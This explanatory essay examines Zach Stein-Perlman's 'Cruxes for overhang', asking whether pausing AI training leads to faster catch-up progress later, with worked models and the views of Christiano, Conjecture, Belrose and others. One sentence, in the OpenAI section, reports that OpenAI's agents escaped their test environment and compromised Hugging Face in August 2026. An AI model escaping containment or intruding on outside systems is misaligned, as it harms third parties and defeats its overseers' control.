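# Zach Stein-Perlman's "Cruxes for overhang": does slowing AI now cause faster progress later?

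## What the post asks and how it defines overhang

In debates about AI policy, overhang is the room developers have to make their systems much more capable in a short time. The word comes up mostly in an objection to slowing AI down. If a government forbids large training runs for some years and then lifts the ban, the objection goes, developers will immediately use everything that accumulated in the meantime, and society will face a burst of progress that is harder to handle than steady progress would have been. *Cruxes for overhang*, a short post of 14 September 2023 by the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, tries to work out when this would happen. Most of the post consists of cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's conclusion, and Stein-Perlman says he does not know the answers to several of them.

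Stein-Perlman wrote the post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. Slowing AI on purpose was by then a public issue. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had argued on the group's site that people who fear catastrophic AI should at least consider trying to stop it from being built, whereas one common plan was to build a safe system first. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In September the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, held a debate on whether to push for a pause. Ben West's announcement, *Debate series* (2023), scheduled it to open two days after Stein-Perlman's post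 appeared. Stein-Perlman took part, as did Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI, who addressed the risks of a pause.

The post is the fourth of nine in *Slowing AI*, a series that Stein-Perlman wrote with AI Impacts' support. The series treats slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. He ranked three of the posts as important, three as good and three as bad, and listed this one first among the good. His introduction to the series warned against treating "slowing AI" as one thing, since he expected some ways of doing it to be bad and others to be great. He takes the same approach to overhang.

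### Compute, algorithms and hardware

A model like GPT-4 acquires its abilities in training, when computers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model's output fits its training data. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Researchers measure it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication, and compare totals in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. As of mid-2026, the largest training run of known size was for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the research group Epoch AI. Stein-Perlman's thought experiments use a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times as large.

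Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get the same capability from less compute. Hardware progress means better chips, which do more calculation for the same money. In an example from outside AI, computers became about 43 million times faster at a benchmark production-planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. These figures come from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, cited in *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place.

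Labs can also spend more, and this has lately contributed most to the growth of training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar grows by only 49 per cent a year. Labs make up most of the difference by using more chips at once and training for longer, which raises their training costs about 3.5-fold a year.

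The post focuses on a compute cap, a rule that forbids training runs above a set amount of compute. Chipmakers could still improve their chips and researchers their methods under such a rule, which raises the worry that AI progress would be faster later. Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023) describes the mechanism using a simpler and harsher policy, a worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities that lasts five years and then ends completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so when it ends, labs can train with far more compute than when it began, and capabilities may rise rapidly until they return to their former trend.

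### Three things people call overhang

Stein-Perlman defines overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable, especially by using more training compute, if they wanted to and were allowed to. One could measure it in orders of magnitude of training compute. For example, if a cap limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP, and labs could manage a useful run of 10²⁸ FLOP within months of its removal, the overhang is about two orders of magnitude. Because the definition covers what labs could do, whether or not they ever get to do it, a huge overhang could exist under a permanent cap and have no effect.

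In an earlier post, *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), Stein-Perlman reported that researchers were using the term in several different ways and that the friends he asked also disagreed about its meaning. He advised dropping the term or defining it at every use.

In its older sense, "overhang" refers to hardware that exists before anyone knows how to use it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a world that already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems when somebody writes the software, so one powerful system would very quickly become many. If the software comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while. This kind of overhang doesn't require a pause or any other policy. The senses are easy to mix up. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang* took "overhang" to refer largely to how cheap a model is to run once it exists, and guessed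 that GPT-4 had needed about 10,000 chips for training but could run on about eight.

A plurality of Stein-Perlman's friends had defined overhang in a variant of this older sense, that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this idea was useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so a claim about hardware is meaningful only relative to a given level of algorithmic progress. He added that decisions should depend on how much hardware a lab could use if it wanted to, and the world's total supply is a poor guide to that.

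"Capability overhang" refers instead to abilities of existing models that nobody has drawn out yet. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the term this way in March 2023, in a passage about GPT-4 that Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew at release what the model could do, and that users would spend years finding out. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) has since used the term in a more economic sense, for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. A compute cap would not stop users from finding new abilities in existing models or getting more value from them. Overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense concerns models that labs have yet to train.

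### The conditional claim

Stein-Perlman asks whether a limit on training compute will lead to rapid progress later, and answers that it will if and only if two conditions hold. The limit must end suddenly or labs must find a way to evade it, and progress must be able to largely "catch back up to where it would have been".

Each condition can fail while the other holds. Labs might be able to leap ahead but never get the chance, because the cap stays in place and they cannot get around it. A government might also raise the cap step by step, so that labs use up the slack gradually. Or the cap might end overnight, but labs might be unable to leap ahead because a training run a hundred times larger than any they have tried fails or wastes most of its compute. Anyone who predicts a burst therefore needs separate evidence for each condition.

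The claim covers only labs that slow down and then suddenly restart, so Stein-Perlman leaves out bursts of progress caused by a large influx of money or a sharp fall in chip prices. He also sets aside a separate drawback of caps, which is that they let weaker labs catch up with the leaders. He distinguishes halting training from halting deployment, the release of models to users. To the extent that labs learn from training, those that halt only deployment still learn how to build more powerful models.

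He considers the second condition using two deliberately simple models. In the catch-up model, an underlying curve of progress continues during a pause, and labs return to it afterward. In the resume model, progress picks up where it stopped and continues at its old rate, so a pause of T years delays everything by T years. He thinks the truth is "somewhere in the middle" but does not know where. If a leading lab pauses alone for T years, it permanently loses T years of its lead in the resume model but can recover them in the catch-up model.

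His graph plots either the size of the largest training run or the level of capabilities against time. A red curve shows progress with no pause, and three other curves show progress with one. The green curve, with no overhang, climbs at the old rate after the pause, so it stays behind the red by the length of the pause. The purple curve, with nearly full overhang, rises steeply after the pause until it has almost rejoined the red. The blue curve, with some overhang, runs between the green and purple. He writes that the curve a real pause would resemble depends on uncertain facts about the world and on the details of the pause.

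### A worked example

The following illustration is not from Stein-Perlman's post. Suppose training compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year and a cap holds it flat for T years. When the cap ends, the largest training runs are gT orders of magnitude smaller than they would have been. Let c, the catch-up share, be the fraction of the delay that labs then recover through faster progress, which is 0 in the resume model and 1 in the catch-up model. The remaining delay is (1 − c)T years, and compute jumps suddenly by cgT orders of magnitude.

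At Epoch AI's current rate of fivefold growth a year, g is 0.7, so a three-year cap opens a gap of 2.1 orders of magnitude, or about 125-fold.

| Catch-up share (c) | Jump in training compute after the cap | Delay that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (resume model) | none | 3 years |
| 0.5 | about 11-fold | 1.5 years |
| 1 (catch-up model) | about 125-fold | none |

The more labs catch up after a pause, the less lasting delay remains and the larger the burst of progress. If they catch up completely, the pause causes no lasting delay and squeezes three years of growth into a short time. If they don't catch up at all, the full three-year delay remains and no burst follows. An argument that a pause would be useless and an argument that it would lead to explosive progress therefore both assume a high c.

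The jump in the table is instantaneous, but in practice it would take time. If labs needed a year to return to the old trend under full catch-up, their training compute would grow 625-fold in that year, instead of the usual fivefold. The jump would also be very expensive, because three years of improvement in chips at 49 per cent a year yields a factor of about 3.3, and the remaining factor of about 38 would have to come from more chips and longer runs.

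A well-timed cap can delay a dangerous system even if labs fully catch up afterward. Suppose that labs would otherwise have built a very dangerous system in the second year, and that it needs more compute than the cap permits. If a three-year cap holds, nobody can build that system before the end of the third year, whatever c is. The formula applies to systems that were further off, so one due in year six would still arrive in year six if c is 1, but in year nine if c is 0. These dates account only for compute, and algorithmic progress during the cap would raise capabilities even if training compute stayed fixed.

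### The four questions

Stein-Perlman divides the problem into four questions. The first is whether catch-up is possible. To explore this, he asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same compute, and whether a lab could quickly do a 10²⁸ FLOP training run without wasting most of the compute.

He then asks whether governments will lift the limit gradually, or whether it will end suddenly or be evaded by labs. A limit might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or governments might drop it out of alarm about a foreign rival.

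The third question, which he calls endogeneity, is how AI progress feeds further AI progress. Better models speed up research and bring in revenue, investment, talent and data. A pause also delays these inputs, and labs miss the chance to prepare for a 10²⁸ FLOP training run by doing one at 10²⁷. He concludes that full catch-up is even less realistic than it first looks.

Stein-Perlman's last question is how bad delayed but rapid progress would be. He compares two years of progress with two years of standstill followed by an instantaneous jump to the same point. The jump seems worse to him, especially when very dangerous models are close, because he thinks time is most useful to safety researchers when they have powerful models to study.

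He then turns to the usual objection, that slowing AI would be bad for safety because it would create an overhang and speed up progress later, and calls it "far too strong". He exempts some kinds of slowing, such as making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas. While compute is expensive, labs don't have much unused ability to scale up, because they already train as much as is worthwhile at that price. But this exemption is less secure than he suggests, because if the high price came from a tax on chips and a later government repealed it, labs could suddenly afford much larger training runs, much as they could after a cap ended.

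Stein-Perlman considers the compute cap the most central example of a policy that might create an overhang, but he says only that overhang "may not be a problem" in that case. His position is therefore compatible with a more moderate worry than the one he rejects. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, holds that overhang cancels part of the benefit of slowing.

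## The case that slowing AI now means faster progress later

Christiano set out this worry in early 2023, in an essay defending his earlier research at OpenAI. He had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of a model's outputs to train it to produce more of the kinds they prefer. Critics argued that RLHF had hastened dangerous systems by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied, in part, that safety researchers would gain little time by withholding such a technique. Without it, people would underestimate AI systems for longer, so progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake.

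He saw ChatGPT as a correction of this kind. He thought it had such an impact because language models had become much better than most people realised, and that people would have realised this soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out. He guessed that holding ChatGPT back would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. One critic, who credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

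Christiano applied the same reasoning to money. If developers slow their spending now, they can increase it faster later from a lower base. He thought it significantly better for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a lab already spending $10 billion on a run would find it much harder to spend ten times as much. Overall, he expected such effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

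In these examples, labs could legally make their systems more capable but do not yet see a reason to, which still counts as overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense. An estimate based on such examples may not apply to a compute cap, which holds back labs that are eager to scale up.

### The arithmetic of a delay

Conjecture, an AI safety company, criticised the essay in a post, and Christiano replied. He found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring catastrophically dangerous AI only half a year closer. Investment, chips, training new researchers and building products all take time, and they speed up by less than a year when AI looks better. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later, and the two effects cancel if later years are worth twice as much as present ones.

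Stein-Perlman argued that later time is worth more because safety research becomes more useful as dangerous systems approach, and because companies and governments do more about a risk once it is immediate. He thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe.

The same reasoning can be turned around to judge a slowdown, although Christiano did not write out the following formula. Slowing AI by one year adds a year of present time and removes c years of later time, where c is the catch-up share. If a later year is worth v present years, the net gain, measured in present years, is

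1 − c × v

Slowing is therefore worthwhile when c times v is below 1. With Christiano's figures, c is 0.5 and v is 2, so the gain is zero. In the resume model, c is 0, so slowing is always worthwhile. In the catch-up model, slowing is worthwhile only if later time is worth less than present time.

Christiano's own estimates range too widely to settle the matter. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023), he applied the argument to language model agents, programs that use a language model to do tasks step by step. Labs were investing billions of dollars in larger models, and he worried that if they put only millions into agents, small extra investments could later bring large gains. His best guess was that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, making c 0.5, but he was sympathetic to values from 0 to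 0.9. If v is 2, then c times v could range from 0 to 1.8. He also thought that v might often be much higher than 2.

A footnote in the same essay adds that c depends on what is slowed. It must average zero across all forms of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings the end a day closer. It is positive in areas with little investment, which can expand easily later, and negative in areas with heavy investment. Christiano thought c was probably positive for software and for spending on machine learning, but well below zero for the quantity and quality of computing hardware. If c is negative for hardware, delaying hardware by a year postpones the end by more than a year, so slowing it passes the test whatever later time is worth.

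The formula measures how much late time is lost but includes no extra penalty for a sudden jump. It also leaves out the benefits of AI that people would have to wait for, the cost of enforcing a limit, and the chance that developers in other countries carry on.

It also assumes that the slowdown happens early. If a pause begins when very dangerous systems are already close, the time it adds is also late time. Each year gained is then worth v, so the net gain becomes v × (1 − c), and the pause is worthwhile whenever c is below 1. By this reasoning, overhang is a much weaker objection to a pause near the end than to one many years earlier.

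### Conjecture's objections

Conjecture argued that no one can remove an overhang without also discovering new capabilities, which speeds AI up. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture wrote that for a few years hardly anyone outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew of this trick, and that the delay drastically slowed progress. But in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano wrote that people discovered the technique several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release. He thought it spread slowly because access to GPT-3 was limited and the technique did not yet work very well. If he is right, keeping it secret would have delayed progress very little.

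Conjecture also argued that because progress is exponential, at least at first, a small push now could bring catastrophe significantly closer. Commenters on the post pointed out that this does not follow. If capabilities are growing exponentially and suddenly double, every later milestone comes one doubling time sooner, no matter when the jump happens. This holds even though the gap in capabilities widens over the years. The "small increase" in Conjecture's graph was also not small, since it equalled a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe.

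One commenter made a better case against Christiano, arguing that closing an overhang early is obviously good only if somebody would almost certainly close it anyway and closing it has no lasting effect on later progress. The second condition is doubtful, because an impressive demonstration attracts money, and researchers who have a better model for longer may learn more from it. Both effects would lower c. Christiano knew the general objection that progress has momentum. He granted that the issue was not completely straightforward, but thought that theory and the previous ten years of AI strongly supported his view.

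A researcher at AI Impacts offered some evidence against his view in the same discussion. In data on AI and other technologies, large advances seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress, as one would expect if c were close to 0. But the work was unpublished, the dataset was small, and the researcher had done no rigorous statistics.

In reply to Christiano, Conjecture argued that the field's present course was largely an accident. If GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn attention to scaling, researchers might have focused on other approaches, such as dividing problems among smaller models. Withholding an idea could then change the direction of research for a long time, and faster progress later would undo little of the delay. Christiano gives more weight to fundamentals such as hardware, funding and talent, and expects others to find most useful ideas soon enough. Much of the dispute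 over c stems from this difference.

Conjecture wanted arguments for advancing capabilities to meet a much higher standard of evidence, because that work already brings money and prestige. This is a fair reason to distrust convenient arguments, but it doesn't help estimate c. Both sides believed that faster progress had become harmful, Conjecture since about GPT-2 and Christiano since about GPT-3, so they were closer on the overall question than the exchange suggests.

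### Which pauses Christiano supports

Christiano claimed that speeding up AI does less harm than people assume. In 2023 he still thought faster progress was probably bad on balance, but he said it was fairly likely that he would later decide progress in 2023 had been beneficial, because the best safety work had to wait for more dangerous systems. He believed that progress long before 2023 would have helped. If someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, researchers would have used up the easy improvements sooner and the world would have had longer to respond to the risk.

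In July 2023 he described himself as ambivalent about "many forms of pause", and in October he explained which forms he meant. According to *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a global, long-lasting and effectively enforced pause on frontier AI would significantly reduce risk if it also stopped the development and production of some kinds of computing hardware. He thought such a pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. A pause on large training runs only in the West, while hardware kept improving, would have more ambiguous effects. It could lead to faster catch-up growth later and push development into countries with laxer rules.

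This distinction fits his estimates of c. A pause that leaves chips alone restrains the things labs can most easily make up for later. Including chips would also restrain something labs cannot make up for. He also suggested a milder policy, in which governments limit how fast the effective training compute of frontier models may grow, which would give society a smoother increase to adapt to.

By late 2026 Paul Christiano wanted some AI development to stop. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. According to Patel's summary, he argues that labs should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China might steal a superintelligence still in development, and the labs could no longer risk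 slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

In 2023 he listed software among the areas where labs probably recover part of any delay. This doesn't necessarily count against his proposal, because if superintelligence may be a year away, a pause now adds time in the period he has always valued most. The pause is also meant to last until the labs have fixed a particular weakness.

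### Better chips, and a pause that nobody dares to end

Belrose reached a much more negative conclusion in the September 2023 debate. She noted that most proposals for a pause did not cover hardware research, and that chips are politically hard to restrict because games and many other industries use them. Between 2006 and 2021, the price-performance of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training, doubled every 2.5 years. If this continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty. Belrose therefore feared that a sudden end to the pause would bring a rapid, fairly discontinuous rise in capabilities. She believed that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI lay in jumps like this, because people would have little time to notice bad behaviour and correct it.

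She did not think lifting the pause gradually would fully solve the problem, because the hardware that labs could legally use would still improve faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause. She also doubted that governments would manage a careful phase-out, since countries outside the pause would be catching up and political pressure to end it would grow.

Hardware contributes less to her argument than it seems to. The compute used in frontier training runs now grows about fivefold a year, so a factor of 16 equals less than two years of ordinary growth. Epoch AI's newer figure for chips, 49 per cent a year, would give a factor of about 54 over ten years, which is still only two and a half years of growth. Labs would have to close the rest of a ten-year gap by spending more.

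Belrose and Christiano also disagree about the ideal case, a worldwide pause. Belrose opposed it because she thought the global institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, also worried that overhang could make a pause hard to end. The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump people expect when it ends, so governments may keep extending it or lift it very slowly. He put the chance of open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10 and 50 per cent. He cited as a precedent Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The moratorium was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant.

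If Barnett is right, overhang makes a burst of progress less likely, because governments that fear the burst will keep the limit in place. He objected to the long pause itself, which he thought would probably require something like a global police state and would delay great benefits. People who combine his argument with Belrose's need to explain why governments would expect the burst and still lift the pause abruptly.

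### The argument for building AI early

OpenAI has used overhang to argue for developing AI soon. On 24 February 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, the company published a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive early and then improve slowly (reposted as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*). He wrote that shorter timelines seemed to make coordination easier and to leave less of a compute overhang, which would make the later stages more gradual.

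*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives a fuller version of this argument. The overhang may be lower now than later, because new computing technology, regulation (such as a moratorium on large training runs) or a sudden inflow of capital could cause a jump in the available compute.

A reader of Altman's statement suspected that he was rationalising what he wanted to do anyway, and complained that the release of ChatGPT had intensified the race between companies. OpenAI's conduct is also in tension with the argument, since a company that believes AGI is safer while compute is scarce should be wary of making compute plentiful. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* made this criticism of Altman on LessWrong, and its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

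OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as believing no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development in August, after its agents escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

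### A model with three overhangs

Maxime Riché tried to work out whether early investment leads to a gentler transition. His *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) adds up the logarithms of three quantities: money spent on training, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Each has limited room to grow, which he calls its overhang. When the total reaches a fixed threshold, AI can do most intellectual work and an explosive takeoff begins.

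Because the threshold is fixed, developers who use up less of one overhang before takeoff must use up more of another. If software research pauses, the world reaches the threshold with more money and better chips, and with more software improvements still to find. Riché considers a software overhang the worst kind to have left, because AI researchers could exploit it quickly, while building a new supercomputer takes over a year.

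But the model also counts against Altman's argument. When Riché made labs use up the investment overhang three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of compute-equivalent a year. Labs that spend more reach the threshold with less efficient software. They also own larger clusters, which can run more copies of the finished model as AI researchers. Without the effect of larger clusters, the speed rose only from 25.5 to 28. Riché found that early investment did not soften the takeoff, as he had expected it to. It made no difference if timelines were long enough for spending to reach its maximum anyway, and made takeoff faster if they were short.

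By the same logic, a compute cap that left software research free and stayed in force until takeoff would reduce the maximum speed, because labs would have to reach the threshold with better methods and smaller clusters. A pause on software research would increase it. Objections based on this model therefore do not apply to every kind of pause.

The numbers are only illustrative. Riché chose several parameters more or less arbitrarily, spent 33 hours on the work and warned that it might be wrong in important ways. The model also measures only the maximum speed of takeoff, whereas Christiano's argument concerns how much time people have with advanced systems beforehand. One commenter objected that Riché had treated the investment overhang as fixed, when it doubles every couple of years as the world produces more AI chips. Early spending gives the overhang less time to grow, which supports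 Christiano's argument. Another commenter pointed out that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody is controlling it, and that a pause might help establish that control.

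## Would AI progress catch up after a pause?

Christiano's best guess was that labs would make up about half of a delay, with a range from none to 90%. Stein-Perlman gives no figure, but later research roughly indicates how the two hypothetical training runs in his AI Impacts post would go.

### A GPT-4-sized run in 2018

Suppose a lab in 2018 had trained a model with as much compute as GPT-4 used. If the model had been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute would matter far more than the date of training, and a lab that regained access to compute after a pause could immediately train a much better model. If the 2018 model had been much weaker, the lab would also have needed the methods and experience that the field gained between 2018 and GPT-4.

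Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the cut over five years is about 180-fold, so the imaginary model would have been about as good as one trained in 2023 with 1/180 of GPT-4's compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of this progress by removing improvements from small models one at a time. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The large gains came from two changes that save a larger share of compute as budgets grow. One was the move from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the basis of today's language models. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take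 as a typical 2023 budget, they estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed 352-fold, the better rule 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold.

A lab in 2018 could have used the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, so the gap comes from multiplying only the other two figures, which gives about 10-fold instead of 180-fold. The true gap was probably larger than 10-fold, because GPT-4 used far more than 10²² FLOP and the figures leave out better data, the training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, and the engineering that lets thousands of chips work on one model. The 352 figure is also extrapolated a long way, from models with at most 29 million parameters. But GPT-4 used thousands of times more compute than any language model of 2018, so even with a 180-fold gap the imaginary model would have been far ahead of the real models of that year, which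 counts in favour of overhang.

The history of the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data supports Stein-Perlman's point that a lab learns from each increase in scale. Researchers published an early version in 2020, based partly on small models. Its error grew with scale, and other researchers corrected it in 2022. A lab that jumped several orders of magnitude at once could have built such an error into its largest run. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this error reduced compute efficiency by less than a factor of ten across much of the range that labs now use. Mistakes of that size would cancel only part of the gain from a hundredfold jump in compute.

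### A run of 10²⁸ FLOP

The other thought experiment is a quick jump to 10²⁸ FLOP. In a footnote, Stein-Perlman describes one extreme where money converts efficiently into compute, and compute into capability, and another where spending on a training run much larger than any before it achieves almost nothing. He again thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

Nvidia's H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a lab would need about six million H100s for two months to complete such a run, at the 30 per cent utilisation that Epoch AI assumes in a similar calculation. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an index of its findings, Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to two million H100s.

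Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning a project and releasing the model. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about six months, building a data centre for several billion dollars takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five years. Some projects are faster, such as xAI's Colossus data centre, which was completed in 122 days. Investors also prefer to scale up in steps, checking the returns each time. Epoch AI expected these delays to slow the growth of compute, but by November 2026 it had found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

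When a cap ended, a lab would already own a lot of chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. By putting all its research compute into one run, a lab could increase its training compute roughly 4- to 10-fold without buying a chip, though it would have to halt its experiments. It could also take compute from the machines that serve its users. An increase beyond about tenfold would depend on how much labs and chipmakers kept building during the pause.

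### Why progress feeds on itself

Stein-Perlman doubts that AI progress would fully catch up after a pause, because a pause also interrupts feedback loops. AI progress brings better research tools, money, talent and data, which speed up further progress. Frightening capabilities could instead lead companies or governments to hold back, but he thinks the net effect is to speed progress up.

A simple model, which is not in his post, shows why such loops lower the catch-up share, c. Let A be the present level of AI and K the inputs that keep growing during a pause, such as chips. If the speed of progress depends only on A, a lab that stops completely for two years then follows the same curve two years late, so c is 0. If it depends mostly on K, the lab restarts with better inputs and moves faster than before, so c is above 0. The more AI contributes to its own development, the closer the outcome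 is to the resume model.

The revenue loop has grown stronger since 2023, as rising revenue gives AI companies more money for compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

A compute cap would weaken this loop only gradually, because companies could keep selling their existing models to more people at lower prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year on average. But for any one level of performance, the decline slows from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. If a cap kept models from reaching new levels of performance, prices would probably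 fall more slowly and sales would grow less.

### The 32,000-fold jump

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023 and published later, applies similar reasoning to everything labs buy. A pause would reduce demand for chips, research, supporting infrastructure and new staff, so companies would invest less in all of them. Many of these inputs also depend on one another in sequence, and working through the steps might take nearly as long after a pause as without one. The author therefore does not expect capabilities to catch up quickly and fully.

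A commenter replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. Nvidia would release three new generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last, so the same money would buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much compute. Algorithms had historically improved faster than hardware, so he allowed another factor of 64 for them. Companies would also double what they were willing to spend each year, which adds a factor of 8 and brings the total to 32,768.

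The hardware figure is much too high. He assumed a new generation every year, although Nvidia had released the two cards he compared about two years apart. He also used their improvement at running models to estimate growth in training compute per dollar, which is only about 3.3-fold in three years at Epoch AI's rate. For algorithms, the estimate by Ho and colleagues gives about a 23-fold improvement over the same period. His spending estimate was cautious, given that training costs have recently grown 3.5-fold a year.

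The table repeats the calculation using the measured rates for chips and algorithms. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, that a pause halves the exponential growth rate of all three inputs.

| Growth over three years | Commenter | Measured rates | Growth rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 64 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Algorithms | 64 | 23 | 4.8 |
| Willingness to spend | 8 | 8 | 2.8 |
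| All three multiplied | about 33,000 | about 600 | about 25 |
| Without algorithms | 512 | about 26 | about 5 |

The bottom row is the better guide to a compute cap. The commenter expected a pause to restrict only the largest training runs. In that case, labs could use better algorithms as soon as they found them, and most of the gain from those algorithms would come during the pause, before any jump. The total also includes progress that would have happened without a pause. At the commenter's rates, AI would have advanced 32,000-fold in those three years anyway.

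How far demand would fall is harder to settle. The essay's author cited the 2023 chip shortage and argued that if manufacturers were cautious during a boom, they would probably be more cautious after losing orders from their largest customers. The commenter answered that Nvidia also sells graphics cards for games, and that demand for chips to run existing models would keep rising. Another reader doubted that people would avoid the field unless they expected a pause to last well over five years.

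The commenter's argument is stronger for a cap on training runs. The figures from Denain and Wu imply that final training runs use only a small share of labs' chips, so most demand for chips would remain, at least for a few years. A ban on all AI research, or a pause that everyone expected to last a decade, would reduce demand much more.

### Looking for overhang in other technologies

Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone would find a good historical analogue. It would have to be a technology that an outside force held back while its main input kept improving. Jeffrey Heninger looked for one in December 2023. He examined several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries on the cost and production of technologies and the other with 21 case studies of unusually fast progress. He searched for a steady trend followed by a pause and then rapid growth back to the trend. Where he found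 this pattern, he checked whether something external had caused the pause and whether better inputs had caused the recovery.

Progress in the land speed record came closest to catching up after a pause. It stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other uses, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. During and after the war, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, which became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. A jet-powered car first set the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for the next two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again.

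Optical fibre fits the expected pattern better, but its pause had a technical cause. One new generation of cables depended on three changes working at once, so it came late and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as each design reached its limits and a new one replaced it.

In the comments, a reader proposed warships as an example of overhang. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s restricted battleships while aircraft kept improving, and between 1940 and 1945 the US fleet grew from about 2 million to 11 million tons. Heninger found signs of overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian navy, but not for those of the other great powers, and he concluded that the data were unreliable. The United States was also at war and would have built many ships even without the treaties.

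Heninger concluded that catch-up growth after a pause is at least uncommon. He suggested that investors might return soon after a ban, but researchers who had moved to other fields would take longer to recruit back. AI also differs from the land speed record in its share of the market for its hardware, which makes overhang less likely. Fast cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines, whereas AI is a major market for graphics processors and the only one for some other chips.

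His search is weaker evidence about a compute cap. Outside forces seldom pause a technology and then lift the pause, so he had few cases to test, and many of his graphs showed no clear trend for progress to return to. None of his examples has an input like training compute, which improves language models fairly predictably as labs add more of it. The search is a good reason not to assume full catch-up, but it cannot establish that c is near zero.

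### Would a cap make labs more efficient?

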